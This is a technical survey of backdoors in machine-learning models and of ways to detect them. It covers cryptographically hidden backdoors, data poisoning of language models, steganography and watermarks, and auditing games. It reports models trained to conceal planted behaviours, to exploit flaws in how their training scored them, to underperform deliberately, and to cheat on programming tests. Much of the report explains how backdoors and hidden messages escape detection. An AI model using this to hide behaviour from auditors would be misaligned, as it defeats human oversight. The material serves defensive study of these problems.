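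The proof is a reduction, showing that anyone who could tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one could also tell the two distributions of random numbers apart. Telling those distributions apart is a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that it is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and have built new encryption standards on that belief.

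Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Its security depends on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting slight extra variation that involves only a few unknown coordinates of random data.

A client could therefore receive a valid proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still get a backdoored model, because the trainer chose the random numbers.

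The Fourier-feature backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. It adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the vector can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, reporting that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. The key would then give the trainer little advantage, even if it stayed secret.

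### Deeper networks and trained classifiers

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to networks with many layers. The first layer is a random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into a smaller set of $m$ numbers and stays fixed during training. The later layers can be trained, but they must roughly preserve the distances between points. Inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

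This backdoor does the opposite of the earlier ones. Adding a secret pattern of +1s and −1s to any input changes every coordinate but barely changes the output. The key holder can therefore make the model give nearly the same output for two different inputs, which could cause false matches or missed detections.

The guarantee is *statistical* undetectability, which limits any test's advantage to about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, however much computing power the test uses. When a million input numbers ($n$) are compressed to a thousand ($m$), this is about 3%. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test can get an advantage of roughly this size. An auditor with a thousand or more independently trained models from the same trainer could in principle combine the weak evidence from each.

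An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a suitable pattern by exhaustive search, but that would be almost no evidence of tampering, because honest models almost always contain such patterns too. Nobody can find them efficiently in a finished matrix, but a dishonest trainer can choose the pattern first and then draw a matrix to fit it. The resulting model is nearly the same as an honest one, and the main difference is that its trainer knows the pattern.

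Hiding this backdoor therefore does not require lattice problems to be hard. Their hardness supports a separate claim, that nobody without the key can find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as those the key holder can find. The ratio of the smallest output distance outsiders can achieve to the smallest the key holder can achieve grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

Bogdanov and colleagues ran a small experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 low-resolution greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. In their illustration, the lists for an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer together than the lists for two different ankle boots. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, not a robust demonstration.

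Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, work with models closer to those in everyday use. Their attack starts from a trained image classifier, which can be a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer. It adds a faint signal to the final layers along a secret direction that involves few coordinates, then covers the signal with random noise. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test with access to the weights can reliably tell the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise.

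The comparison uses a noisy clean model because the distribution of honest weights for a trained network is unknown. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy is a fair substitute because, if the original classifier's decisions are clear enough, the noise changes none of them and a sound detector should accept the copy. But an auditor with the original file could see immediately that the weights had changed. If honest publishers seldom add such noise, its presence could also be a reason to investigate, although it would not prove a backdoor exists.

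The experiments covered three network designs on three image collections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the design. Across the nine combinations, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where zero is no better than guessing. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An auditor who knew the original score would easily notice a fall of 8.5 points on a test set of 10,000 images. The proof describes what happens as the layers grow very large, so it does not rule out such a test on a network of ordinary size.

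Results for language models depend on a much more demanding tool, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles programs so that no efficient test can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour produced a given scrambled version. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Kalavasis and others that uses it to hide backdoors from white-box tests in a class of neural networks and language models. Even the models without backdoors in that class must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models do not, and the scrambling remains far too slow for practical use. The result shows that hidden backdoors are possible in language models of a special form, but not that a trainer could hide one this way in a model a company already runs.

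### What the proofs leave open

Each theorem shows that some backdoor in a particular class of models escapes a particular class of tests. Other planted changes may be much easier to find. For example, a data supplier can influence the weights only through training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted this way would usually fail the white-box standard, because existing statistical methods can detect traces of the poisoned examples.

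The signature proof also assumes that the auditor has to come up with an input that the backdoored and clean models answer differently. When a customer uses the backdoor, the bank's logs record such an input with a valid signature, so the auditor doesn't need to forge one. Rerunning that application on a clean reference model would expose the difference, but the auditor still has to pick the right application among millions.

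A bank that bought its only model from a dishonest trainer has no clean copy to compare it against. The copy it trusts contains the same backdoor, so rerunning loan applications on that copy will give the same answers. The bank would need a model from an independent trainer, but two honestly trained models also give different answers on some applications, so a difference would not prove that there is a backdoor.

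### Remedies that do not depend on detection

To prevent the trainer from hiding the secret in the random numbers, the client can supply those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. The same remedy should work against the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, where the dishonest trainer also changes only the randomness of the first layer.

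Because the trainer could ignore the random numbers the client supplies, the client also needs *verified training*, in which the trainer proves that the delivered weights came from the agreed algorithm, data and random numbers. This would also rule out weight edits made after training, like those of Choudhary and colleagues. But the proof takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. The client also has to know which algorithm to ask for. Many clients hire a trainer for its expertise and let it choose the method, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

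Another remedy accepts the suspect model and changes how the client uses it. The client adds random noise to each input many times, runs the model on every noisy version, and averages the answers. For a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, let $g(x)$ be the average under bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

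If the trigger moves the input by much less than $\sigma$, the averaged answer barely changes for any model, even a maliciously built one. For example, to keep the answer from moving by more than 0.25, $\sigma$ has to be about 15 times the distance the trigger moves the input.

The noise also makes the answers less accurate. Under the paper's assumptions about the inputs and correct answers, it raises the average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $L$ measures how quickly the correct answer changes as the input moves. Averaging also takes computing time. By the bound the paper uses, a client needs about 1,060 runs of the model for each answer to be within 0.1 of the true average with 99% confidence.

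An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a backdoor that needs larger changes to the input. The client can respond by adding more noise, but too much noise makes the model useless on ordinary inputs. Noise is therefore a good remedy only if the client has some other way to notice large changes to the input.

### Whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives

Searching a model for an unknown trigger may be impossible, but a live system has an easier task. When someone uses a trigger, the system has that input in front of it and needs to decide only whether to trust its answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

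1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$, which gives yes-or-no answers, from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the opposite answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the full description of the function.

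The share $\varepsilon$ means the same as in rare-input change. A class of functions is *defendable* to the extent that some strategy wins this game with high probability against every attacker.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker knew it in advance, it could choose an original function that already made an exception for that input, then create $f^*$ by moving the exception elsewhere. Whether given the original function or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with one exception and an unrelated input.

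A trainer who sells altered loan decisions to any customer nearly follows this rule, because the backdoor has to work for whoever buys one. But if the trainer needs only one secret phrase to work, they can choose that phrase, and the positive results below give no guarantee.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the size $d$ of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's lowest achievable probability of error is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to the 50% of a random guess.

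The defender draws a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the input being checked. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. The error is provably at most about $15d\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs altered. With $d=1{,}000$ and one input in a million altered, the bound is 1.5%.

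Rarer changes are harder for an auditor to find by sampling random answers, but they are easier to handle here because a function that differs from the original on very few inputs has to be unusual near those inputs. However, the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights. For this guarantee to be useful on a network with a billion weights, the share of inputs with altered answers would have to be well below one in a billion. The strategy in the proof also takes exponential time.

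Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient strategies. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, the same method of retraining and voting gives an efficient defence. They show that the converse is false by constructing a class that is easy to defend but that no efficient algorithm can learn.

Decision trees give a more natural example of a defence that is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 20 tests to reach receives only about one input in a million. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoored tree may differ from it on at most one input in a trillion. Any trigger on which the two trees disagree must then reach a leaf at least 20 tests deep in at least one of them.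 A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any input that reaches a leaf that deep.

This defence looks at how the model computed its answer and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences in richer classes, but give an example that shows the difficulty. In their example, the trigger gives every step of a logical formula a combination of values that is also common on random inputs, so a defender who looks for unusual values one step at a time will find none.

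Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of general logic circuits of reasonable size has no efficient defence against backdoors, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the original circuit uses a secret key to compute answers that look random to anyone without the key. The backdoored circuit uses a restricted key that works on every input except the trigger, and the wrong answer for the trigger is written in separately. Obfuscation hides this addition, and without the full key the defender cannot tell that the written-in answer is wrong. Even when given both the circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can detect the backdoor only negligibly better than by guessing.

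The same defender could easily spot the trigger with the full key that the attacker used to build the circuit. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying defenders who also know how the model was produced, for example from its training data and training record.

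## Changing which random draw a user receives

In Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, the dishonest trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training. Once a model is running, its host also controls the random numbers used to pick each answer. Whoever controls them can choose which draw each user receives, and so favour particular users without changing the model.

### The same 300 yes answers, given to different people

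Suppose 1,000 people ask a language model the same question, and the model answers yes with probability 30%. The software samples the answers correctly, and 300 are yes. Before anyone sees a reply, someone rearranges the replies so that 100 favoured people all get a yes.

| | Favoured 100 | Other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers, honest draws (typical) | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Yes answers after rearrangement | 100 | 200 | 300 |

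About 30 of the favoured people would have received a yes anyway. To give the rest a yes, the interferer changes the answers of about 70 people outside the favoured group from yes to no, so around 140 people get a different answer from the one randomly drawn for them.

No test on the answers alone can detect the rearrangement, because the batch still contains exactly the same answers. Testing question-answer pairs doesn't help either, since everyone asked the same question. Even the order of the replies doesn't help if, as far as the auditor knows, every group of 100 people is equally likely to be the favoured one.

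An auditor who records who received each answer and knows who might be favoured sees a yes rate of 100% among those people and 22% among everyone else. If the system were drawing answers honestly, the chance that 100 people named in advance would all get a yes would be $0.3^{100}$, or about 5 in $10^{53}$. Three people would be enough for a result significant at the 5% level, because the chance that all three would get a yes is 2.7%.

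The auditor must name the group before looking at the answers, since any honest batch with 300 yes answers also contains 100 people who all got a yes. An auditor with no particular suspicion can list many possible groups, such as customers of one bank or holders of one type of account, and apply the Bonferroni correction. If one of a thousand listed groups matches the favoured people exactly, it needs only nine members to stand out. With a million listed groups, it needs 14. The log must also record whatever feature the favoured people share, which is a harder requirement to meet.

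Draw selection is an offsetting change if the auditor treats the user's identity as part of the input. The probability of a yes is then 1 for a favoured user and about 0.222 for anyone else, and the average over all users is still

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.222=0.3.$$

An auditor with a reference model can detect this interference without knowing who is favoured, by comparing the reference model's 30% rate with the rate in the answers that ordinary accounts receive. If the auditor's sample includes no favoured users, about 260 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 22%, at a 5% false-positive rate. If the interferer favours only one person in 1,000, the shortfall is 0.07 percentage points and the auditor needs about 3.4 million answers.

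### When the interferer favours one person

Statistics cannot reveal that an interferer favoured one person on one question. An honest system would give that person a yes 30% of the time, so a yes is unremarkable even to an auditor who knows whom to suspect. The auditor can learn what the answer should have been only by replaying the draw from its seed, and the replay is useful only if the interferer could not choose that seed. The auditor normally needs the host to disclose the seed, although *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can sometimes be recovered from the text.

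Repeatedly favouring the same person is easier to detect. If someone asks 20 unrelated questions, each with a 30% chance of a yes, an unaltered system will answer yes to all of them about once in 29 billion attempts.

An interferer can make the pattern harder to detect by favouring people only some of the time. Suppose the 100 favoured people get 38 yes answers instead of the expected 30. That excess is 1.7 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. After ten such questions, the group has 380 yes answers instead of 300, an excess of 5.5 standard deviations.

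### Counts that vary too little

The number of yes answers in an honest batch varies, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times 0.3\times 0.7}\approx 14.5.$$

About two-thirds of honest batches therefore contain between 286 and 314 yes answers. An interferer who replaces the random draws with a fixed quota of 300 removes this variation. Only 2.8% of honest batches contain exactly 300, and the chance that three honest batches in a row all do is about 1 in 48,000.

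An auditor can also detect a less rigid quota. If the count varies by only half as much as it should, ten batches give the auditor more than an 80% chance of noticing. But someone who draws the answers honestly and then rearranges them keeps the natural variation, so this check catches only interference with the count.

### What the theory of hidden messages proves

Draw selection is closely related to *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking communication. In both, someone chooses among outputs that an honest source could have produced, and an observer tries to detect this.

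Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the observer's task as a hypothesis test between innocent and altered messages. He measures security by the relative entropy between their distributions. If $P$ is the innocent distribution and $Q$ the altered one, this is

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The relative entropy $D$ is zero only when the distributions are identical. A small value limits every possible test, because the gap between a test's power and its false-positive rate is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. For example, raising the probability of a yes from 30% to 31% adds about 0.000235 to $D$ per answer. Over 1,000 independent answers, $D$ is about 0.235, so the gap cannot exceed about 0.34. For an auditor who sees only the answers, the rearranged batch has a relative entropy of zero.

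*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) uses a weaker standard, under which the distributions may differ as long as no efficient observer can tell. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) describes the corresponding experiment. The observer picks a message, receives either communications that hide it or ordinary ones, and has to say which. The scheme is secure if the observer is right barely more than half the time. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist, an assumption which the signature backdoor also depends on.

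Their method, called rejection sampling, uses a key shared by the sender and receiver. A keyed function labels every possible text 0 or 1. To send a 1, the sender draws texts from the ordinary source until one has the label 1, then sends that text. The receiver uses the key to compute its label. Without the key, the labels look like coin flips unrelated to the texts, so the chosen text looks like any other draw.

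The source also needs enough *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable its texts are. If it nearly always produces the same text, redrawing usually gives the same text and label. The sender then has to send the wrong bit or wait for an unusual text, and sending unusual texts too often changes the distribution.

In a later journal version, Hopper and colleagues also argued that secure steganography requires both one-way functions and the ability to sample from the source. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Provably Secure Steganography Does Not Necessarily Imply One-Way Functions*, dispute the need for one-way functions. They give a protocol that they describe as unconditionally secure for any communication channel. An auditor therefore cannot assume that breaking one-way functions would expose all hidden messages.

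All these guarantees apply only when the observer lacks the sender's secret key. In the yes-or-no example, the list of favoured people serves as the key. The answers look random without the list, but anyone who has it can see the pattern immediately.

### A watermark that fixes the draws

Language model providers have a legitimate reason to control random draws, because doing so can let them recognise their own text later. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) presents a watermark for this purpose that no efficient observer can detect without the key. As with undetectable backdoors, the observer's advantage in telling the altered model from the original must be negligible, even if the observer can query both and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier replies.

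The simplest version works for a single response. The software represents each token as a string of 0s and 1s (about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens), so choosing a token becomes a series of two-way choices. The secret key is a list of numbers $u_1,u_2,\ldots$ drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the model assigns probability $p_j$ to a 1 at position $j$, the software outputs 1 when $u_j\le p_j$ and 0 otherwise. Because $u_j$ is uniform, the output is 1 with probability exactly $p_j$. The key determines every choice, but a user who doesn't have it sees outputs that follow the model's original distribution.

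The provider can later recognise the text without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities. Each 1 in the text scores $\ln(1/u_j)$ and each 0 scores $\ln(1/(1-u_j))$. Text unrelated to the key averages 1 point per position. In watermarked text, a 1 is more likely where $u_j$ is small, which raises the average to

$$1+\ln 2\cdot H(p_j),$$

where $H(p_j)$ is the entropy of that choice in bits. A choice with probabilities of 30% and 70% averages 1.61 points. If one option has a probability of 99.9%, the average is only 1.008, so text made of near-certain choices carries almost no watermark.

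If the software used the same list for every response, a repeated prompt would always get the same reply. Christ and colleagues avoid this by computing new numbers from the key, the position and an identifier unique to each response. The provider needs the identifier to check the text, but printing it in the reply would reveal the watermark. The software therefore draws the opening of each response with ordinary randomness until it is so improbable that two responses will almost never share it, then uses that opening as the identifier. The key then determines the rest of the response, and the detector tries each possible opening in turn.

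*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extended this watermark to carry any hidden message, again with a proof that nobody can detect it without the key. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that hidden-message schemes for language models can carry almost as many bits as the entropy of the response. For 1,000 yes-or-no answers, each with a 30% chance of being yes, that entropy is about 881 bits.

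Christ and colleagues also proved that an observer with unlimited computing time could detect any watermark that marks a meaningful share of replies to some prompt. The observer collects a modest number of responses and tries every possible key on them, about $3.4\times10^{38}$ keys if the key is 128 bits long. This method fails if the key is a list of random numbers long enough to use each number only once, because watermarked and unwatermarked responses then have identical distributions. The observer also couldn't detect the rearranged yes answers, because the interferer used honest draws and there is no key to find.

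### Why a near-certain answer leaves little room

An interferer who wants the totals to stay normal can only hand out answers the model produces anyway. Suppose the model answers yes with probability 99.9%, and the interferer wants one particular person to get a no. A batch of 1,000 users gets one no on average, and 37% of such batches get none. If the chance of a no is one in a million, 99.9% of batches get none. When a batch has none, the interferer has to wait for a no or insert one, and regularly inserting them raises the total number of no answers above what the model would produce.

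Christ and colleagues proved a related limit for watermarks. An auditor can detect any watermark that marks responses with $t$ bits of entropy or less, using a number of queries that grows exponentially with $t$. A yes with probability 30% contains only 1.7 bits, so any watermark that marks it must change its frequency enough for an auditor to notice.

But the theorem doesn't rule out the rearranged yes answers. A watermark detector has to recognise marked text from the text alone, so marked answers must appear more often than they otherwise would. An interferer who favours certain people already knows who they are, and so doesn't need to recognise their answers afterwards.

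High average entropy is not enough for a watermark either. Christ and colleagues describe a model that nearly always returns an empty reply but occasionally returns a very long random one. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily large, but an undetectable watermark can mark only the rare long replies.

### Reused keys produce repeated answers

Practical watermarks often reuse a limited supply of random numbers. In one family, the secret key is a fixed list, and each response starts from a random place in it. Starting twice from the same place with the same prompt gives the same reply. If the list has $k$ starting places, the expected number of different replies after $n$ queries is

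$$k\left(1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^n\right).$$

For 1,000 queries, this is about 251 different replies when $k$ is 256 and 791 when $k$ is 2,048. An ordinary model asked for a story will give close to 1,000 different replies.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, built a test on this difference. They sent the same story prompt 1,000 times, collected 50 tokens each time, and measured how quickly new replies appeared. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, the median *p-value* (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no watermark) was $3.7\times10^{-105}$ for the shorter key and $1.8\times10^{-6}$ for the longer one. The test detected both keys in every run on all seven models they tried, at an estimated cost of $0.28 per test at GPT-4o's prices in late 2024. On unmarked text from one of the models, Qwen2 7B, it gave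 a false positive in 10% of runs at one temperature setting, twice the intended rate.

The test depends on whole replies repeating exactly. Gloaguen and colleagues tried switching the watermark off at random for some tokens, using Llama 3 8B:

| Tokens without the watermark | Median p-value, key of 256 | Median p-value, key of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.5\times10^{-59}$ | 0.00043 |
| 2% | $1.3\times10^{-29}$ | 0.032 |
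| 5% | 0.00073 | 0.65 |

If 5% of tokens are unmarked, only about 8% of 50-token replies contain no unmarked token, so exact repeats become scarce. Gloaguen and colleagues note that more queries can restore some of the lost power. A longer key also reduces repeats. With a million starting places, 1,000 queries would produce an average of only 0.5 repeated pairs. A longer key weakens the watermark, but this matters only to a provider that wants to recognise its text, not to an interferer.

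Another family of schemes computes each draw from the key and the last few tokens. To avoid repeats, the software remembers which sequences it has already used and draws normally when one recurs. Gloaguen and colleagues asked models to choose between two fruits, first with the sequence already in memory and then with the memory cleared before each query. Normal draws gave a mixture of both fruits, while in the strictest scheme the key always produced the same one. With 75 queries in each condition, the test detected this scheme in every run on all seven models, for about $0.10. The auditor must be able to get around the memory, for example by waiting for it to clear or by switching accounts.

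Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through their public interfaces and found no evidence of a watermark, with p-values from 0.135 to 0.998. These results cover only the kinds of watermark their tests target and do not apply to later models, including those that carry the watermark Anthropic described in 2026. After Google released SynthID-Text, the watermark it uses in its Gemini app, Gloaguen and colleagues adapted a test for watermarks that shift token probabilities and detected SynthID-Text in an open model.

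They did not test the scheme of Christ and colleagues directly because text generation was too slow to be practical. Instead, they modified a simpler watermark to switch on only after sufficiently unpredictable text, which is the main idea behind that scheme. As they raised the required level of unpredictability, the provider's detector weakened, but the outside test lost power faster.

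## Experiments that plant a targeted change and then search for it

Researchers can measure how easy a change is to detect by planting one themselves. Because they know which answers they altered, they can compare the effect on those answers with the effect on ordinary test scores. They can then have people or programs without that knowledge search for the change.

### How few documents it takes

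Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents a data supplier would need to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

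The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is 200 when each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherently.

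For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text. A 2024 study used 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Few suppliers could insert that many unnoticed, but 250 is within reach of anyone who can publish web pages.

To see whether a backdoor affects ordinary test scores, the team resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. This took five batches of poisoned text, out of about 143,000 in the full run. They then trained the model on 995 clean batches and compared it with the original on eight standard tests. The largest fall was 1.0 percentage point, the largest rise was 0.6, and the average change was −0.04. On the test with the largest fall, the team's rerun of the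 clean model differed from its published score by 1.5 points. An auditor who saw only these scores would have no reason to suspect the poisoned model.

These tests do not contain the trigger, so they can measure only the side effects of planting a backdoor.

A supplier's backdoor may not last, however. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this one. Souly and colleagues also found that their backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But in 2024, Hubinger and others at Anthropic found that backdoors planted at a later stage could survive such training, particularly in larger models. The 2025 experiments therefore show that a supplier can easily plant a backdoor, but not that a finished chatbot would still have it.

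The team also planted backdoors during *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned only on clean data.

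Targeted poisoning of language models predates these experiments. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Wan and others in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. Someone hired to train a model can also edit its weights directly instead of poisoning its data. Choudhary and colleagues did this with image classifiers, which lost some accuracy as a result.

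In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and trained clean models for comparison. Depending on the model, the backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively in general or about one famous person. The triggers worked reliably, and scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. But some models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and poisoned models became easier to *jailbreak* (trick into answering requests they would normally refuse). An auditor who happened to measure these side effects could notice that something had changed. In most of these models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, far more than in the models of Souly and colleagues, so an attacker who used less poison might cause fewer side effects.

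### Compression changes more answers than a backdoor does

Compression can alter many more answers, even when nobody intends to change them. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies and counted *flips*, the answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across seven tests and six compression methods, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but the flip rate reached 13.6%. Only the mildest method left nearly all answers unchanged.

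A change in accuracy shows only the net difference between losses and gains. If 13.6% of answers flip between right and wrong and accuracy falls by 2 points, 7.8% of answers have become wrong and 5.8% have become right.

Such a close balance is surprising. Most answers are right to begin with, so random damage should spoil more answers than it repairs. On a four-option test, a right answer can also change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to land on. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the average gap was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Compression adds small errors to the probabilities, and a small error is more likely to swap the top two choices when they are close. Wrong answers therefore change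 more often, as these MMLU results for one 4-bit method show:

| Model | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 34B | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Suppose Llama 2 70B gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression then makes 30 right answers wrong and changes about 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 right answers, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points while 48 answers switch between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that the chance of a changed wrong answer becoming right is usually above one in three, because a model rarely rates the other options equally. This brings the gains closer to the losses.

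Compression flips more answers on harder tests. Two compression methods flipped 12% to 30% of answers on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, compared with 2% to 4% on a trivia test. These figures leave out wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers, which users who rely on a particular answer may also notice. Including these changes would raise the count on MMLU by another 43%.

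Singh's 2026 analysis of published comparisons also found flips, even where the two accuracy scores tied exactly. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that Xu and others defined a flip rate for compressed language models in 2021, and examines how to predict flips from changes in the underlying probabilities. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compresses a small decision model and counts every change in its top choice across 1,494 test items. It also reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and orderings to measure how many flips occur without compression.

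With such a baseline, counting flips is a good way to find offsetting changes, but it is no better than accuracy at finding a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test. A heavily compressed model with no backdoor could show far more flips than a backdoored one.

### Blind searches for hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to look for signs of it elsewhere. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to identify it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known example, which Marks and others, including researchers at Anthropic, ran in 2025. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and three of four teams discovered this. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, because even if they were interchangeable, the result would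 be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and others, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human auditors cannot repeat the same test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an automated investigator based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They had also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

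The investigator always had ordinary chat access, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. None of the tools gave it the training data.

| Extra tool | Access it needs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | Answers | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal values to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |
| Many trial openings for the model's reply | Answers, with control of how each reply begins | 51.6% |
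| Many samples of what the model expects users to write | Answers, with control of the raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | Answers, with control of the raw prompt | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed more control than a chat window gives, but they did not require reading the weights. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

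Deeper access sometimes hurt because the investigator pursued false leads, often faults that models adjusted by the honesty tool reported but didn't have. In other cases, a tool produced a good clue that the investigator failed to interpret. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool that reads internal activity found signs related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

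One of the planted behaviours closely resembles interference aimed at particular users. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that read its weights helped. When the investigator had the model generate typical user messages, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

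Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess it.

These success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a clean model, because every model in the set had a planted behaviour. A run could also count as successful even if nine of the investigator's ten guesses were wrong. An auditor who has to decide whether anything is wrong at all faces a harder task.

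### Recovering a trigger from the weights

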